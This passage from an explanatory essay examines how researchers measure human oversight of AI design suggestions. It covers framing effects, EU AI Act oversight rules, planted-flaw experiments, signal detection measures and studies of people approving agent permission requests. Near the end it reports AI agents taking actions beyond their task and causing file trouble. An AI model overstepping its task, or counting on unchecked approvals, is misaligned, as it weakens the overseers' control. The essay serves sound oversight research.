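2. The headline is vague.
3. The date is too small.
4. The date is too pale.

The tool suggests enlarging the date and darkening it. She accepts the larger size, reduces it slightly and dismisses the darker color. She could honestly rate her control 7 out of 7, and the log would record an acceptance, an edit and a dismissal. Neither the rating nor the log would show that the photograph is still dull and the headline still vague.

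She can still replace the photograph. The tool's influence depends on whether its suggestions end her search for problems, for example because the poster now seems finished or because she has used up her time on the date. If she had already decided to replace the photograph, the suggestions might have done no harm and saved her some work. Control over framing therefore depends on the designer's habits and when suggestions appear, as well as on what the tool offers.

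Researchers could measure this influence by assigning the suggestions at random, as in the writing experiments. One group of designers would get suggestions about type and another would get equally good suggestions about photographs. Afterwards, researchers would look only at the changes that designers made by hand:

framing effect = share of manual changes that concern type in the type group − the same share in the photograph group

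If the shares were 60% and 35%, the framing effect would be 25 percentage points. Researchers should leave out accepted suggestions, because these would differ between the groups by design. They should also leave out follow-up changes, such as moving the headline to make room for a larger date. A third group without suggestions would show which problems designers notice on their own.

An easier check would be to have designers write down their goals before the session. If a designer listed the photograph but never returned to it after the suggestions began, the AI may have diverted her, though she may also have changed her mind for good reasons.

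### Templates and colleagues also frame choices

Comparing AI suggestions with a completely free choice would be unfair, because designers rarely have one. A concert template already places the photograph at the top and the date at the bottom. A colleague who says the date is too small directs attention to the date, as the tool does. The example that misled Jansson and Smith's students did not come from an AI. Even the version of Atelier without AI panels offered a fixed list of settings chosen by its developers.

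*Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* makes this case for research in which people design their own health software. Participants without design skills have usually needed a researcher or designer to interpret their idea and turn it into a working prototype. When they use generative AI instead, the AI does some of that interpreting. Participants may even gain influence if they can see a prototype within minutes and reject it without offending anyone.

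There are still reasons to think AI suggestions influence designers differently from templates or colleagues. In the 2026 experiment on standardised testing, arguments had more effect when they appeared as suggestions during writing than as a list beforehand, and a template is more like the list. People can also browse a template library to see roughly what it contains. It is harder to find out what a model tends to favour, and Jakesch and colleagues note that even its developers may not know. Colleagues have blind spots too, but these vary from person to person, whereas a popular model may steer thousands of designers in the same direction.

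AI can also widen the range. *FocusGen* (2026) argues that most tools for exploring designs help with "known unknowns", such as which colour to use once the designer has decided to vary it. It proposes simulating a varied audience whose comments may challenge the designer's original idea. A simulated concertgoer might complain that they can't tell from the poster what kind of music the band plays. The designer would still be responding to AI, but to a question about the poster's purpose instead of a ready-made change to its date.

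The fairest test would compare AI suggestions with the help designers already use. Researchers could give one group a template library, another a colleague's comments and a third AI suggestions, then have independent judges rate the quality and variety of the posters. If all three groups produced equally narrow ranges of posters, the problem would come from working with suggestions in general. If only the AI group's range was narrow, researchers could not have learned this from the group's acceptance rate or control ratings.

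## Testing whether people catch bad suggestions

Even when an AI tool addresses the right problems, some of its suggestions will be bad. A designer who accepts 14 of 20 suggestions has a 70% acceptance rate whether she rejected the six worst or the six best. To find out whether she is overseeing the tool, researchers need to know which suggestions were flawed and what she did with them.

### What oversight requires

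The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias), interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Reject, undo and stop buttons provide only the last two abilities, while the others depend on what the person knows and notices. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

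These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for AI used in sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Most design tools will fall outside the rules. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The rules also cover regulated products, including machinery and medical devices. A tool for laying out concert posters belongs to neither group, so for design software the Act is mainly useful as a description of what oversight involves.

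In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) give a philosophical account of what effective overseers need: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to decide and follow through, and the intention to prevent harm. The first condition rules out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The disconnected sliders that Carrera and colleagues gave to writers were also pseudo-options.

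A working button can also be a pseudo-option if the person has no authority to use it. The software may let a junior designer dismiss a suggestion, but their manager may insist on the AI's layout. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a crash.

Overseers also need time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look there, or to focus on borderline cases.

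Rejecting every suggestion would also be poor oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines oversight as effective when it makes harms rarer and less severe, including the harms that people cause by intervening. For example, a designer who rejects a correction to a misspelt headline makes the poster worse.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two broad ways to check whether oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has heard of automation bias. Or researchers can watch people oversee the system and record whether they detect its errors. The checklist is much cheaper, but an organisation could pass it with overseers who catch no errors. Official standards might settle how much testing the EU AI Act requires, but by October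 2026 European standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management.

### An experiment with planted flaws

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports the clearest test so far, run during a data science class at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to settle a debate about teaching. The language model GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising the proposal. Four were sound, and four contained a flaw planted to test whether students would reject those suggestions.

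| Subject of the suggestion | Planted flaw |
|---|---|
| Theory | Cited an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references |
| Data | Recommended an irrelevant data source |
| Analysis | Drew a logically wrong conclusion from possible results |
| Structure | Put the main hypothesis after a long background section, which doesn't suit a proposal |

Each flawed suggestion had a sound counterpart on the same broad subject. One researcher checked 152 of the suggestions by hand and found that 147 were sound or flawed as intended. The other five were all meant to be sound but had some defect, such as an overstated theoretical claim, so a few students may have been right to reject a "sound" suggestion.

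All eight suggestions appeared at once, above a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. The main comparison involved 129 students. Of these, 65 were randomly assigned to only accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 to also write a brief reason for each decision.

Requiring students to give reasons for their decisions made them accept fewer flawed suggestions without making them accept fewer sound ones. Students who only made decisions accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also gave reasons accepted 86% and 41%. The drop for flawed suggestions is unlikely to be due to chance and appeared for all four types of flaw, though chance could easily explain the increase for sound ones.

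A third group of 62 students could accept all the suggestions with a single choice, as in many commercial tools, and 32% did so. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but didn't have to give reasons, 31% accepted all eight. Removing an "accept all" button may therefore do little on its own to stop people from accepting everything. When students had to give reasons, 16% accepted everything, although the difference from 31% narrowly missed statistical significance. A software error prevented the third group from selecting several individual suggestions, so their choices of individual suggestions can't be compared with those of the other groups.

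The results also suggest that warnings are a weak safeguard. Every student saw the note about mistakes, yet those who gave no reasons accepted nearly two-thirds of the flawed suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on what providers must do and neglects how a system's design and context cause overreliance. Asking users for a reason changes the design instead of only raising awareness, as a warning does.

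### Measuring discrimination

Discrimination is how well a person's acceptances separate sound suggestions from flawed ones. A standard measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a faint signal from noise:

*d′* = *z*(share of sound suggestions accepted) − *z*(share of flawed suggestions accepted)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. If people accept flawed suggestions as often as sound ones, *d′* is 0.

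A companion measure, response bias (*c*), describes how readily people accept suggestions in general. It is the average of the two *z* values with the sign reversed, so a negative number means a tendency to accept. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how people respond to AI recommendations. Applying both measures to the pooled rates from the student experiment gives these results.

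| | Decisions only | Decisions with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| All suggestions accepted | 73% | 64% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 0.88 − 0.39 = 0.49 | 1.08 − (−0.23) = 1.31 |
| Response bias, *c* | −0.63 | −0.43 |

Students' ability to tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, measured by *d′*, more than doubled, while overall acceptance fell by only nine percentage points, to 64%. From the acceptance rate alone, students would seem to have become slightly more sceptical. Overall acceptance would also have been 64% if they had accepted 63% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones, but *d′* would then have been slightly below zero.

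Pooled rates can hide differences between students, so researchers should also calculate *d′* for each person. This is awkward with only four suggestions of each kind, because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. Researchers commonly add half an acceptance to each count and one suggestion to each total to solve this. A student who accepted everything would then have a rate of 4.5/5, or 90%, for both kinds and a *d′* of 0. A student who accepted all four sound suggestions and one flawed suggestion would have rates of 90% and 30%, and a *d′* of 1.8.

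The practical value of better discrimination depends on how common flaws are. Half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, far more than students would normally see, and Tao and colleagues warn against treating the acceptance rates as estimates for real use. If only five in 100 suggestions were flawed and the same rates applied, people would accept about 3.3 flawed suggestions without giving reasons and 2.1 if they wrote a reason each time. They would have to write 100 reasons to avoid accepting about one flawed suggestion.

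Even this may be optimistic, because people often miss rare problems. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a target object. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Similarly, a designer who has seen 50 good suggestions in a row may barely check the next one.

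### Time spent and reasons given

Students who accepted everything decided faster than the others in their group.

| Median time for all eight decisions | Accepted everything | Rejected at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 53 seconds | 121 seconds |
| Decisions with reasons | 123 seconds | 297 seconds |

Within each group, short decision times were thus a sign of uncritical acceptance, but no single cut-off would work for both groups. Selective students who gave no reasons typically took two minutes, and so did students who gave reasons but accepted everything. The latter presumably spent much of that time typing their reasons.

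For students who rejected at least one suggestion, giving reasons added about 22 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, giving 100 reasons would take over half an hour. That is a lot of time to spend stopping one bad suggestion in a poster, but not much if the suggestion concerns a load-bearing bracket. A design tool could ask for reasons only when a change is risky or hard to reverse.

The students' reasons were often shallow. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave vague approval, such as "worth adding". Others relied on general rules, such as that extra evidence always helps, or repeated the AI's claims about better flow and readability. Some students rejected all four flawed suggestions with the same reason, "Not really necessary".

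Some students made the right decision for the wrong reason. Twenty-four rejected the invented theory because it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 of the students who rejected it mentioned that it might be false. The others could have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument. Some also seemed to believe that a proposal should avoid counterarguments, which could lead them to reject good advice. A high *d′* therefore means that people separated sound from flawed suggestions in this set, and their reasons help predict whether they would do so with others.

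Asking for reasons helped, even though many of the reasons were shallow. It may have made students think about each suggestion, but it also slowed them down and may have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues think it unlikely that the hint alone explains the improvement, because students did not become more suspicious of sound suggestions. They propose an experiment in which one group writes something equally long that does not involve judging the suggestion. If that group improved as much, the extra time would be the main cause.

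The study was also limited to one course and one kind of writing, and students received no grade, so they had little incentive to write careful reasons. The researchers did not assess whether the revised proposals were better. Because the data were anonymous, they also could not test whether students who already knew the subject benefited most. If those students did benefit most, requiring reasons could widen the gap between experts and beginners. For example, a novice may only be able to write that a typeface "looks fine", while an experienced typographer can explain why it will be hard to read at a distance.

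### Recording the person's own choice first

Acceptance doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. If a designer already planned to enlarge the date, she would have made the same decision without the suggestion. Researchers can identify such cases by recording her own choice before she sees the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use this sequence to define two rates:

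reliance on AI = times the person switched to the AI's correct choice / times the person was wrong and the AI was right

self-reliance = times the person kept their correct choice / times the person was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose that in each of 20 trials, a designer judges which of two layouts is more legible, sees the AI's choice and then decides again. In ten trials she is wrong at first and the AI is right, and she switches in six of them, so her reliance on AI is 60%. In five she is right at first and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her choice in four of them, so her self-reliance is 80%. She and the AI agree in the other five, so those trials don't measure how she handles disagreement.

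Berger and colleagues analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When AI advice contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. These figures imply a *d′* of about 0.43, close to the 0.49 for students who gave no reasons, but a response bias of +0.63, a strong tendency to reject.

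The students' bias was −0.63, and they seemed to trust AI far too much, while the dermatologists seemed to trust it far too little. This may be because the students had no recorded choice to defend. A suggestion to cite a theory may also concern something they had never considered, whereas a dermatologist has already formed a view of a mole. Design suggestions can be of either kind. The poster designer might resist a proposal to replace a photograph she chose with care but accept a change to line spacing she had never thought about. Asking for her choice first could also make her more stubborn, so this method may understate how readily people accept suggestions in normal use.

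Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure in which a person and the AI decide independently and a second person settles any disagreement. In simulations using the same datasets, this was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It was also worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI wrongly disagreed with the first person, the second person rejected the AI's choice only 47% of the time. The procedure did better overall because the AI was usually right, which shows that a team can become more accurate while catching fewer bad suggestions.

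### Usable tools, unchecked output and routine approval

People can like a tool that asks them to check its work and still see little need to check it. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, an AI system for reviewing scientific literature. It drafts research questions, searches for papers and writes a report, but a researcher must approve its work at several checkpoints. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers, tried it for about 15 minutes and gave it an average usability rating of 3.78 out of 5.

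The questionnaire also asked how much participants trusted the summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two participants (35%) chose 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral and 19 chose 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third would accept unverified output, and that a checkpoint then gives only the appearance of oversight.

This is a reasonable warning, but the study measured stated trust rather than behavior. Someone may trust a report and still check it before publication. Nobody completed a full literature review, and the study did not test whether participants could spot an error. If the summaries were accurate, high trust may have been justified. A stronger test would be to plant a false claim in a report and count how many people approved it at the checkpoint.

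More is known about how people respond to AI agents that ask permission to run a command or change a file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests from the programming agent Claude Code. Like any acceptance rate, this doesn't show how many of the requests were sensible or whether people read them. In the paper's own survey, 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read such requests carefully.

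Other evidence suggests that people often approve AI actions with little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. This was nearly as common among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the rest (67%). Developers who review code carefully apparently do not always review actions carefully.

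*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people approved agent actions that went beyond the task, separately from other requests. When these actions appeared in permission prompts, people in three groups approved 40%, 46% and 67% of them. The highest rate was in the group that had written its own permission rules. That doesn't prove that writing rules made people careless, because this group saw only the actions that its rules referred to them.

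The content of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files, so reading it carefully would not have helped much. Design tools have an advantage because a preview can show a suggestion's effect directly, but they lose it when the suggestion also changes something outside the preview.

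### What counts as a flaw in a design?

Some design decisions have much clearer answers than others, so researchers can sometimes tell whether a designer accepted a wrong suggestion. But a poster rarely contains an error as plain as a student's proposal citing a theory that doesn't exist, and two good designers may disagree about almost every choice in the poster.

| Suggestion | How to judge it |
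|---|---|
| Sets small grey text on a white background | Calculate the contrast |
| Enlarges the date until it covers the sponsor's name | Calculate the overlap |
| Shrinks the sponsor's logo to 30 mm when the client requires 40 mm | Compare with the brief, the client's written instructions |
| Sets the headline in a thin typeface when the designer wants people to read it from across the street | Ask people to read it at that distance |
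| Changes the background from blue to green | Ask the designer which she prefers |

Contrast has a widely used formula in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines:

contrast = (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

Here *L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The usual minimum contrast is 4.5 for ordinary text and 3 for large text. Grey text with a luminance of 0.32 on white has a contrast of 1.05/0.37, or 2.8, so it fails both. These minimums are for screens, and a printed poster in dim light may need more contrast, so researchers should plant clear failures rather than borderline ones.

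Software can detect overlap by checking whether the rectangles around two elements intersect. Overlap isn't always a flaw, since designers often place a headline over a photograph on purpose. A better rule would count only cases where one element hides information in another. The brief can supply further rules, such as requiring the correct start time or allowing at most two typefaces.

A designer may also break a rule deliberately, such as by accepting faint text so that people step closer to the poster. To distinguish this from an oversight, researchers can ask her at the end of the session to list any departures from the brief or from normal legibility rules. If she lists the faint text and explains it, she noticed it and chose to keep it. Researchers should ask before pointing to the text, or she may invent a reason to avoid admitting that she missed it.

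If software can detect a flaw, it could also block it, so the designer would not need to catch it. Planting such flaws mainly tests attention, and designers who notice poor contrast may still miss subtler problems. The survey of developers supports this caution, because those who reviewed code carefully were not reliably careful about approving actions. A good test should therefore include flaws that require judgement.

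Researchers can base some of the bad suggestions on the designer's own criteria. Before the session, she might write that the poster's headline must be readable from 15 metres and that the band should look more important than the venue. Researchers can then plant suggestions that work against these criteria and check them with independent readers. If nine out of ten readers say that the venue now looks more important, the suggestion is flawed for this poster, although it might suit one that advertises the venue. People's goals often change as they work, so researchers should ask at the end whether each criterion still applies.

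The change from blue to green is a matter of taste unless the brief or one of the designer's goals concerns colour. Counting it as sound or flawed would only measure whether she agrees with the researcher, so the researcher should exclude it from the calculation. In the following example, two designers each accept 14 of 20 suggestions.

| | First designer | Second designer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
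| Flawed suggestions accepted | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Matters of taste accepted | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 70% | 70% |
| *d′*, with the correction for small numbers | 1.3 | −0.8 |

The first designer usually recognises a flaw, while the second is more likely to accept a flawed suggestion than a sound one. The two accept suggestions about matters of taste equally often, but this doesn't affect either conclusion. The test also doesn't measure whether the posters are good, since a poster can follow every rule and still be dull.

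Design studies should score the finished poster as well as the first click. The students had to decide before they saw the revised text, but a designer may apply a suggestion to inspect it, notice that the larger date now covers the sponsor's name, and undo the change. A designer who keeps the larger date and moves the sponsor's name has also caught the flaw. A flaw should count as missed only if it remains in the final poster without the designer's knowledge.

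### The cost and ethics of planting flaws

Flawed suggestions should resemble sound ones in size, wording and position, or people may spot them for reasons unrelated to the flaw. For example, half the designers could see the date enlarged to 60 mm, which fits, while the other half see it enlarged to 90 mm, which covers the sponsor's name. Before the test, independent designers should try to find each flaw, with plenty of time to look. If they can't find it, a participant's failure to notice it is weak evidence about oversight.

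A short test reveals little about one person. If a designer catches six of eight flaws, the 95% confidence interval around her 75% score runs from about 35% to 97%. Researchers can use such a test to compare two interfaces across many designers, but they shouldn't use it to decide whether a particular designer is fit to oversee an AI.

Researchers could avoid deceiving participants by waiting for the tool to make its own mistakes and having experts identify them afterwards. These mistakes would also be more realistic than planted ones. But if 5% of suggestions were flawed, a designer would have to see about 160 to encounter eight flawed ones, and the experts would have to judge all of them.

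Planting flaws means deliberately giving people bad advice, and participants who don't know about it can't give fully informed consent. But if researchers reveal exactly what they are testing, participants will look for flaws more carefully than usual. Researchers commonly compromise by saying beforehand that some suggestions may be unsuitable, then identifying every planted flaw afterwards. Tao and colleagues embedded their experiment in a normal class activity, collected no names and followed it with a discussion of AI feedback. The university's ethics board approved the use of the data for research after the course had ended.

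The risks are greater in paid work, where a planted error could reach the printer. Airport security offers a partial model for reducing them. Some X-ray machines insert images of fictitious weapons into pictures of real luggage, and the software notifies the screener soon afterwards that the image was a test. A poster tool could reveal each planted flaw within minutes and block the export of any file that still contained one. It would also have to correct any later changes that depended on the flaw, which is harder than removing a test image from an X-ray.

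Organisations would also need to repeat the tests. Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often, for example whether every AI update or change of staff should trigger a new one. Cursor's completion model changes several times a day, so testing people after each update would be impossible. Organisations could instead plant occasional flaws as an ongoing check, but staff should know that the programme exists and how their employer will use the scores. Too many planted flaws would make a good tool seem unreliable, and designers might start rejecting its sound suggestions.
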